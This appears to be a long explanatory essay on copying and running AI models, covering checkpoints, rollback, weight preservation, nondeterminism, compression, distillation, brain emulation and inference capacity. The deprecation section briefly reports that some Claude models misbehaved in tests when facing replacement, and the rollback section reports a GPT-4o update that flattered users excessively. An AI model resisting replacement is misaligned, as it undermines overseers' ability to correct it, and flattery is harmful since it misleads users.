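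*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a fault caused by mixed numerical precision. Anthropic runs its models on three makes of chip. On Google's chips, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable. The software then sometimes excluded the most probable token. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

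### Checkpoints, rollback and retired models

Developers save a model many times during training because the run uses thousands of processors for weeks, and some of them fail. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Developers can resume a run from the last saved state, or checkpoint, so they lose only the work done since then.

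A checkpoint for resuming training is larger than the finished model because it also stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of that weight's recent adjustments. In a common arrangement, the checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion weights. The developer must also record how far the run had got through its data. Besides allowing recovery from accidents, checkpoints let a developer train a tax specialist and a medical specialist from the same saved state without paying for pretraining twice.

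If an update to a model in service causes problems, its developer can use a saved copy to roll back to a version that worked. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began restoring the previous version three days later. Anthropic rolled back faulty serving code in September 2025. It also rolled back a change on one model where its engineers had failed to reproduce the suspected bug, because rolling back would do less harm than leaving a fault in place.

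Rollback restores the system's earlier state but doesn't undo what the system has done in the outside world. If the tax firm saves an instance on Tuesday, the instance files the bakery's return on Wednesday, and the firm restores Tuesday's state on Thursday, the instance has no record of the filing and may file again. The firm therefore needs a log of outside actions that it never rolls back, and the restored instance has to read that log before taking any further action.

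Developers also have to decide what to do with models they have replaced. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or makes significant use of internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users prefer a particular old model, researchers want to compare models over time, and some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

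Preserving a model costs far less than keeping it available. Anthropic called preservation a small and low-cost step, whereas the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available to paying users of its website, without promising the same for later models. Running a stored model again in 2040 would require its weights, tokenizer and template, as well as software written for the chips in use by then.

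### Why identical files give different answers

Even a perfect restoration may not repeat the original's answers word for word, usually because randomness is deliberately built into how the system chooses words. If the model gives "deductible" a 60% chance of coming next and "allowable" 40%, the computer normally draws one at random in those proportions, so two identical copies will choose different words 48% of the time. When temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero, the computer always takes the most probable token, so in theory every copy should give the same answer.

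In practice, copies still differ because computers round numbers. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it cannot store the 0.1 alongside such a large number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a language model does billions of additions for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, found that the order varied because of how servers batch requests. A server processes requests from many customers together, and to stay fast, its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. This changes the rounding, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between customers. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because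 the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times.

The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two options must have been almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference could decide between them. Each later word depended on the words before it, so the answers drifted further apart. When the researchers changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

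The first difference here was harmless because Queens is in New York City. Differences can do more harm on long problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero while varying the type and number of processors and the batch size. For one small reasoning model, answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens and accuracy by up to 9%.

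Exact repeatability used to slow models down considerably. In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output could reduce a whole batch's speed by 56%, and suggested that this may be why operators mostly used the method for debugging. The slowdown has since shrunk sharply. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) added only 4 to 17% to the time per token on two mid-sized models. An auditor who wants to reproduce exactly how a model reached a figure could reasonably ask for exact repeatability, though most clients only want the figure to be right.

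Randomness makes it harder to check a restored system by its behaviour. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly on average, two runs of the same system on separate sets of 1,000 questions will often differ by one or two percentage points, and occasionally by three. A 3% drop like the one from Anthropic's instruction about length is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. Giving both systems the same questions helps, as does asking each question several times. Even then, the firm can only estimate whether the two systems perform equally well, although it can establish within minutes whether their files match.

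### When copies stop being alike

Copies differ much more once they get different work. After a week, the instances serving the bakery and the software firm each have information the other lacks. Duplicating the bakery instance halfway through its work produces two copies that share the information it had gathered by then, but not what either finds afterwards.

Philosophers have long argued about which of two such copies, if either, is the original mind. It seems they can't both be, because they would then have to be the same individual as each other, yet one may know about a missing receipt that the other has never seen. Derek Parfit, who discussed human versions of this case in the 1980s, concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. The question may matter to an upload deciding whether to let someone delete it, or to a court deciding who is responsible for a copy's actions.

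Each copy of an AI system can do tax returns because it runs the same weights, and the question of who each instance is makes no difference to how well it does them. A firm can measure that skill without answering the question. Capability also depends on context. A copy that has spent a week on a bakery's case will handle the bakery's next question better than a fresh copy, so the firm has a practical reason to save contexts as well as weights.

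### Smaller copies that lose something

An exact copy needs as much memory as the original. Developers who want a copy that is cheaper to run can compress the weights, a process called quantization. If each weight is stored in four bits instead of 16 bits, it can take only 16 possible values. If those values are 0.004 apart, a weight of 0.0137 is rounded to 0.012. The trillion-weight file shrinks to about half a terabyte, which the 10-gigabit connection can carry in under seven minutes.

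The loss from compression is often small. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) reports more than half a million evaluations of compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An eight-bit format that keeps a separate scale for each number lost essentially nothing, and a simpler eight-bit format lost 1 to 3%. The four-bit versions did about as well as the simpler eight-bit ones.

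Compression harms a model's performance more on long documents. Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found an average loss of 0.8% at eight bits, but losses of up to 59% at four bits on some tasks with long inputs. The losses were also hard to predict. One four-bit method lowered a Llama model's performance by 32% on a task where it did not harm a Qwen model of about the same size. Moonshot AI includes very long answers in its tests because short tests can hide the effects of compression. A tax firm whose clients send 80,000 tokens of papers should therefore test a compressed copy on whole client files. Mekala and colleagues tested models released in 2024, and some developers have since avoided the problem by training with four-bit weights. Moonshot did so for most of Kimi K2 Thinking, so the four-bit file is the original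 and does not need compressing afterwards.

Distillation usually loses more. It trains a second model (the student), normally a smaller one, to imitate the first model's outputs, and the student need not contain any of the original weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to train several smaller models. R1 has 671 billion weights and scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size, kept most of the measured skill, scoring 72.6% and 62.1% on the same tests. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% and 33.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, it reached only 47% in mathematics.

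These scores probably understate the loss, because R1's examples were rich in mathematics, programming and science, the subjects tested. A student learns little about anything its teacher's examples don't cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters at first. Closer testing showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had hardly improved on tasks that were rare in their training examples. If the tax firm distilled its model using only ordinary returns, the student might write a fluent but wrong letter about a foreign trust.

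### Copying a human brain

Researchers who study copying brains make a similar distinction. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs, and "emulation" for one that matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Hanson's uploaded contract lawyer would have to be an emulation, because her skill includes much that she never wrote down.

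Researchers have mapped complete nervous systems only for small animals, starting with the 302 neurons of a roundworm. A map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024, and in September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In mammals, researchers have densely mapped only small pieces of brain. The largest from a mouse is one cubic millimetre, according to the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and the largest from a human is about the same size, or 0.00007% of a human brain.

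A map of the wiring is also much less than a copy. It records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each one is, how long signals take or how each cell behaves electrically. After the male fly's map came out, people posted videos of a virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The program that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track and made little use of what the fly "saw". Still, wiring alone can reproduce some of what a brain does. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a model of the female fly's brain the same properties and adjusted one overall constant by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model activated neurons that control feeding.

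That success may not carry over to human expertise. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, while in the cortex of mammals much depends on learning. The skills a surgeon acquired in residency are probably stored largely in the strengths of the connections between her neurons, which current maps don't include.

Bigger simulations exist, but size is a poor measure of how faithfully a simulation copies a brain. The Allen Institute and partners in Japan have simulated a whole mouse cortex in its resting state on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems linked a fly brain model of some 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model was based on Shiu's published work and that Eon had not released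 the new part, the connection to the body. Zanichelli and colleagues write that a shortage of data limits all such models. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual. Mapping requires slicing up a dead brain, so they can't go back and measure what they missed.

The cost of mapping a brain is falling fast. A 2023 estimate for a whole mouse brain, described in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, was 17 years and more than $7 billion, mostly for people to correct errors in the computer's tracing. The essay argues that new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that correcting the tracing of a human brain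 would take 300 billion hours, at the three and a half hours per neuron that one project needed. That is a year's work for 150 million people, so mapping a human brain depends almost entirely on automating the correction. The Asimov Press essay expects a human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Both draw on work for the same 2025 report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

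## How many copies the available computers can run

Copying a model's file takes minutes, but a tax firm that wants to run a thousand instances seldom needs a thousand copies, because instances on the same server can share one set of weights. The server loads the weights into memory once, and inference doesn't change them. Each new instance adds only its share of the arithmetic and its context cache, the memory where the server keeps the results of processing that instance's context. Without the cache, the server would have to reprocess the context, such as a bakery's receipts, for every word it generated.

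The number of instances that fit on a server is easiest to work out for a model with published specifications. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Most of the weights take up four bits each, so the whole set needs roughly 0.9 terabytes. A suitable server is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 processors that work as one machine. NVIDIA lists its processor memory as 20 terabytes and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processors can read that memory, as 576 terabytes a second.

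### Producing one token

In the first stage, called prefill, the server runs the client's 80,000 tokens of papers through the weights, many tokens at a time, and saves the results in the cache. The server then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the processors must fetch weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Reading all of V4-Pro's weights takes about 1.6 milliseconds, long enough for the processors to do the arithmetic for several thousand tokens.

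Servers therefore batch requests, reading the weights once to produce the next token for hundreds or thousands of instances. Using only 49 billion weights per token reduces the arithmetic, but a busy server must still read nearly the whole model for each large batch, because tokens from different clients use different parts of it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out how far batching helps. The example is Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, on the GB200 rack that preceded the GB300. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Reading the weights for those 1,000 steps takes about 869 milliseconds in total, however many users there are. Each user then adds about 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The processors can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the batch takes:

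time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5B) and 1.5B

With 100 users the batch takes 919 milliseconds, and with 800 it takes 1,269, so eight times as many users add only 38% to the time. The two terms are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that point, each new user slows down the others without increasing the rack's total output. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the turning point comes at about 130 users. Operators can still serve many more users than the turning point, because at 870 users this idealised rack would give each user hundreds of tokens a second, far more than anyone can read.

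Many operators also use speculative decoding. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so it reads its weights fewer times. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

### The two ceilings

The first limit on the number of copies is arithmetic. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is where the 2 comes from:

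copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active weights × tokens per second per copy)

NVIDIA advertises 1,080 quadrillion four-bit operations a second for the GB300 rack, but V4-Pro multiplies four-bit weights by eight-bit numbers. Current chips do this only at their eight-bit speed, which for this rack is 360 quadrillion. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 measured runs of a similar model, it found that servers reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed. That leaves 234 quadrillion usable operations. At 30 tokens a second, or about 22 words, the ceiling is

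234 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 30) ≈ 80,000 copies

Memory sets the other limit:

copies = (total memory − weights) ÷ context cache per copy

vLLM's developers calculate that a context of about a million tokens needs a cache of 9.62 gibibytes, and say that more compact number formats roughly halve this in practice. Halved, the cache takes about 5.2 gigabytes, or 0.39 gigabytes for the tax client's 80,000 tokens. The rack has 19.1 terabytes left after loading the weights, enough to hold the caches for about 49,000 such clients.

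| Context per copy | Cache per copy | Copies that fit in memory | Copies the arithmetic allows at 30 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 tokens | 0.13 GB | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| 80,000 tokens | 0.39 GB | 49,000 | 80,000 |
| About a million tokens | 5.2 GB | 3,700 | 80,000 |

The lower number in each row is the limit on copies, which is set by arithmetic when contexts are short and by memory when they are long. The last column is too high for long contexts because the formula leaves out the extra arithmetic a model does to attend to earlier text.

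The design of the cache greatly affects how many copies can run with long contexts. V4's predecessor, V3.2, needs 8.7 times as much memory for the same context, which would cut the number of copies at a million tokens each from 3,700 to about 425. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4's cache at roughly 2% of the size of an established design, and only about 70 copies would fit with that design.

Large servers also use less of their memory for the weights. V4-Pro can run on a server with eight processors, but nine such servers would each have to store their own 0.9-terabyte copy of the weights. If the nine servers had 20 terabytes of memory in total, 12 would be left for caches, compared with 19 on the rack.

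### What a real rack manages

Real servers run far fewer copies than this. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some of them 200 turns long, and adds agents until the server becomes too slow. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input. With V4-Pro on the GB300 rack, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per processor, or 4,140 for the whole rack, which is about a twentieth of the lower ceiling. Three quarters of requests had to run at 30 tokens a second or faster, and 95% had to start producing an answer within ten seconds.

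Much of the gap arises because the formulas cover only writing, while agents also read a great deal. Whenever an agent opens a file or runs a program, the server has to process the new text. A copy writing 30 tokens a second needs 44 minutes to write 80,000 tokens, and reading that many takes at least as much arithmetic. The reading also comes in bursts. In a similar test, described in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, agents start subagents, each with a fresh context that the server has to process from scratch. When many subagents start together, all the agents wait longer for a first token.

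Memory bandwidth is another reason. At its full stated bandwidth, the rack can read its 20 terabytes only 29 times a second, so any model that had to read its whole cache for every token would fall short of 30 tokens a second on a full rack. V4 avoids some of this reading by using only selected parts of the cache. But Epoch AI's fit also suggests that servers achieve only about 30% of their stated bandwidth, a figure that includes the time spent exchanging data between processors.

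Some of the gap will probably close as software improves. Artificial Analysis saw better configurations for V4-Pro appear almost daily after its release. Tuning also complicates comparisons between chips. The H200, an older NVIDIA processor, ran only 1.4 agents, but Artificial Analysis had configured it, whereas NVIDIA had tuned the GB300.

A firm that rents its copies is limited by their price. Moonshot AI charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so a copy writing 30 tokens a second costs about 43 cents an hour, plus the charge for input. The same output costs about $3.24 an hour with GPT-5.5, whose price per output token is 7.5 times as high.

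### Fast copies or many copies

An operator can make each copy faster by running fewer of them, but this greatly reduces total output. With fewer copies in each batch, each step requires less cache reading and arithmetic, and spreading the model over more processors lets them read the weights faster.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked through the extremes of many slow copies and few fast ones for a hypothetical model with ten trillion weights, running on a thousand of the powerful chips he expected in 2027. Filling the memory of every chip gives 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips, with only ten users per instance, gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. These copies are 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

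A tax firm with a thousand returns to prepare would choose many slow copies, while someone waiting for one long calculation in which each step depends on the last might pay for a fast one. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to very high speeds, partly because of fixed delays. Epoch AI's fit includes a delay of about five milliseconds per token, which alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

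Some companies sell hardware designed for speed. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that keeps its data on the chip itself, and Dean lists its bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes a second, 36 times that of the whole GB300 rack. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so V4-Pro's weights alone would fill 21 of these chips, which cost $2 million to $3 million each. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, OpenAI and other leading labs are evaluating such systems for work where even a brief delay matters, such as spoken conversation.

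### From copies to workers

The number of copies doesn't measure how much work they could do. In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, counting only tasks OpenAI's models could already perform. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on OpenAI's computers and the number of ChatGPT messages. To convert that into workers, it then needed to know how many tokens a day's work takes.

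One way to estimate the number of workers is from the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 80 million workers. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job, so a second method counts the tokens models use on real tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion would equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

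Some earlier estimates compared computers with brains instead. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 10²⁵ operations a day that OpenAI had available for inference would run only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate. The estimates differ mainly because a brain appears to do far more computation per word. At 380 words a minute, it would perform about 10¹⁴ operations per token, hundreds of times more than the 100 billion to 600 billion that Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 uses. Nobody knows the brain's figure with any precision. More importantly, this method assumes that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, and GPT-5 evidently didn't on the software tasks.

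Tokens per finished task are the best of these measures because they are based on completed work. They can also be used to convert the rack's copies into an equivalent number of workers. A copy writing 30 tokens a second around the clock produces 2.6 million tokens a day. If it needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, it does between a third of one person's work and three people's work. The rack's 4,140 copies would then equal about 1,300 to 13,000 workers on tasks the model can do.

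Worldwide estimates differ for similar reasons. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed calculated from prices that an hour of expert labour takes about half an hour on an H100, the NVIDIA processor that analysts use as a unit of computing. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, about 1% of the world's knowledge workers.

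*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a similar estimate of 6.8 million agents for early 2026, but it required 100 tokens a second from each agent and assumed that eight processors together produce only 3,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI counted 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. At the measured 4,140 copies per rack, those racks alone could run 87 million copies of V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second each.

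### Two forecasts

Dean's April 2025 forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research. He expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of the company's computers to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. His detailed table instead lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.

So far the hardware is ahead of his forecast. He expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. He predicted the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's count of NVIDIA's newest chips implies roughly 21 million. He also expected a leading company to spend $40 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

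About 2,000 GB300 racks running V4-Pro could already roughly match the 258 million tokens a second that Dean forecasts from 600,000 fast copies. But the racks would be running 8.6 million slower copies, and V4-Pro is not superintelligent. The forecast depends much more on how capable each copy is than on the number of tokens. Dean assumed that research by the AI itself would shrink the best model from ten trillion weights to two trillion during 2027 while making it vastly more capable, which the hardware figures can't confirm or rule out.

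*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates a different quantity, the number of "digital minds", meaning AI systems with enough traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and an ability to learn that people might reasonably ask whether they deserve moral consideration. Its median estimates, based on demand for each use, are 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 253 million in 2035. Its moderate scenario based on chip supply gives 44 million in 2030 and 532 million in 2035.

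The supply figures assume that digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing, and that each needs only as much as Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. V4-Pro uses seven times as many weights per token, which would cut the 2030 figure to about 6 million, but raising the share to 0.1% would more than offset this. Shiller also expects digital minds to be switched off much of the time. He expects a virtual friend to run for six hours a week, so the capacity for one continuously running instance could in principle serve 28 of them.

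Shiller concludes that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds before computing does. That is plausible for virtual friends, because people have only so many hours for conversation, but less plausible for digital workers. Shiller lists research as a use that could absorb practically any amount of computing, and software companies are already buying more than their suppliers can comfortably provide.

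### What raises and lowers the limit

The ceilings above are for one model, but the computing needed for a given level of skill keeps falling. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

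If the whole 13-fold fall in price came from models that need less computing, a rack that runs 4,000 copies of the tax model this year could run 52,000 equally skilled ones next year. But some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, which don't increase the number of copies the firm's existing rack can run.

Developers also use much of the gain to build larger models. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token, according to SemiAnalysis. The arithmetic formula implies that the GB300 rack could run at most about 37,500 copies of it at 30 tokens a second, fewer than half as many as of V4-Pro. Next year a firm will be able to afford many more copies at this year's level of skill, but may not be able to afford many more copies of the best model.

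New hardware also adds capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips, which limit long-running agents.

Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed worldwide was rising about tenfold a year in spring 2026, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was rising 3.4-fold. It estimated that NVIDIA's newest chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests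 were short, but if requests were long they might not be able to serve even this one profession. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. Still, Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

Memory chips are scarce too. According to the market researcher IDC, AI was taking about half of the available supply by December 2026. The shortage most affects agents with long contexts, because cache memory limits how many can run.

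Electricity limits how many racks a site can run, but each copy needs little power. NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt works out to about 16 watts each, slightly less than a human brain uses. The true power use per agent is higher, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only the power used by processors and their memory, not by cooling and networking. On the older H200, each agent needed about 385 watts, so a data centre that cannot get a larger grid connection can still run many more copies by replacing its older chips.

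Running copies takes computers away from training. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. That many operations could run at most about 100,000 copies for a year at 30 tokens a second each. A developer that has just trained a model can therefore use the same computers to run many copies of it, but this delays the next model.

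Developers use only part of their computing to run models, which is called inference. Epoch AI estimated that inference took about 44% of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Customers share that part with the company's own staff, and by October 2026 OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month.

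## Using copies separately: many jobs at once and many attempts at one job

A tax firm with a thousand copies of an AI system can give each copy a different client's return, or give all of them the same difficult return and keep the best result. In both cases the copies don't need to communicate, so the firm avoids the coordination that a team of agents needs.

### A different job for each copy

Suppose one instance takes an hour to prepare a tax return. A thousand instances can prepare a thousand returns in that hour, while a single instance would take about six weeks. The firm pays for a thousand instance-hours either way, so using copies saves time but doesn't reduce the total computing.

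*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents that Stanford researchers organised like a drug company. The agents' largest job was to record the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials. Each copy took a trial and worked on it without needing to know what the others had found. It first looked the trial up in the official American registry. If the registry had no result, it searched journal articles, then company statements and regulators' documents. It worked out whether the trial had met its goal, noted the side effects and filled in a standard record.

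A Polish account, Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka*, puts the number of agents at 37,075 and the time at about six hours. The researchers calculated, without running it, that one agent would have needed about 1,839 hours. That gives

speed-up = 1,839 ÷ 6 ≈ 306

which is less than a hundredth of the number of agents. Dividing 1,839 hours by 37,075 agents gives three minutes each, so if they had all started together and taken equally long, the job would have ended in three minutes. The likeliest explanation is that only about 300 ran at any moment, with a new one starting whenever another finished. Suppliers of AI models commonly limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and public databases do the same. A few very slow trials, or a final step that had to wait for all the records, could also account for part of the six hours.

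Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* gives a longer time, under a week for roughly 50,000 trials, which may include the analysis that followed. If the trials took a full week, the speed-up would be only 11 times. A person who spent an hour on each trial would still need 28 working years.

The records showed that drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40% more likely to advance from the first phase of trials to the second, and 48% more likely to reach the market. No single trial could have shown this. It is a pattern in past data, and the project's website, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, describes its analyses as hypotheses that need further testing. Random mistakes by individual agents would mostly cancel out over so many trials, but if every agent misread the same kind of trial in the same way, adding trials would not correct the error.

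Anthropic ran a similar search with 950 Claude agents, which looked through DNA databases for unknown systems built around reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. 爱范儿's Chinese article *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) reports that in 21 hours the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. An agent noticed that one candidate sat beside evenly spaced repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and humans did all the laboratory work. The agents used 210 million tokens, or about 2,800 a second. Fewer than a hundred copies writing steadily at 30 tokens a second could produce that many, so here too the number of agents is an inflated measure of how much was happening at once.

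### One gene per agent

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a study with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, under the title *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. PerturbAI had disrupted genes in mouse brains and recorded the effects in about 8 million cells. Each agent took one disrupted gene, examined how the cells had responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, nearly 2,000 agents did this work in 32 minutes.

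PerturbAI estimated that people would need months to a year to do the same work. The estimate assumes that they would work through the genes one at a time, and no human team did the work for comparison. The 32 minutes also exclude the months spent producing the data and, as menow.fr's *Des milliers d’agents IA analysent des cellules de cerveau de souris* points out, the experiments still needed to test the agents' explanations.

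The researchers compared the many agents with a single agent. Biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that they preferred the many agents' report in 75% of reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest a tie. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that on the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 references and the many agents cited more than 700.

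A lead that large is unlikely to be luck, and the obvious explanation is that one instance with hundreds of genes in its context can give each of them very little attention. But the biologists judged qualities such as novelty and strength of evidence, and a novel, well-referenced explanation can still be wrong. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more computing, because thousands of agents use far more than one. A fairer comparison would be with a single agent that took the genes one at a time, with a fresh context for each. Its reports should be about as good, and at 32 minutes or less per gene it would finish 2,000 of them within about six weeks. Using copies would then save up to about six weeks, which is a large benefit, but it wouldn't make the science much better.

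Some of the findings also depended on comparing genes. Tsc1 and Tsc2 work together to regulate cell growth, yet disrupting each one had different effects in certain neurons of the cerebellum. An agent that saw only Tsc2 could not have noticed the difference. A person or another agent has to compare the separate reports, and that work grows with the number of copies.

### Many attempts at the same job

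The other use is to give every copy the same problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63% and three hundred give 95%. Someone who can run three hundred attempts can get a right answer out of a model that nearly always fails, provided they can recognise which answer is right.

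If p is 0, the formula gives 0 for any k. If nothing in the weights or the context shows that the state tax office requires its supposedly optional schedule, a million copies will all leave it off. Because the copies choose tokens partly at random, p is seldom exactly 0, but a one-in-a-billion chance is no more useful to the firm than no chance.

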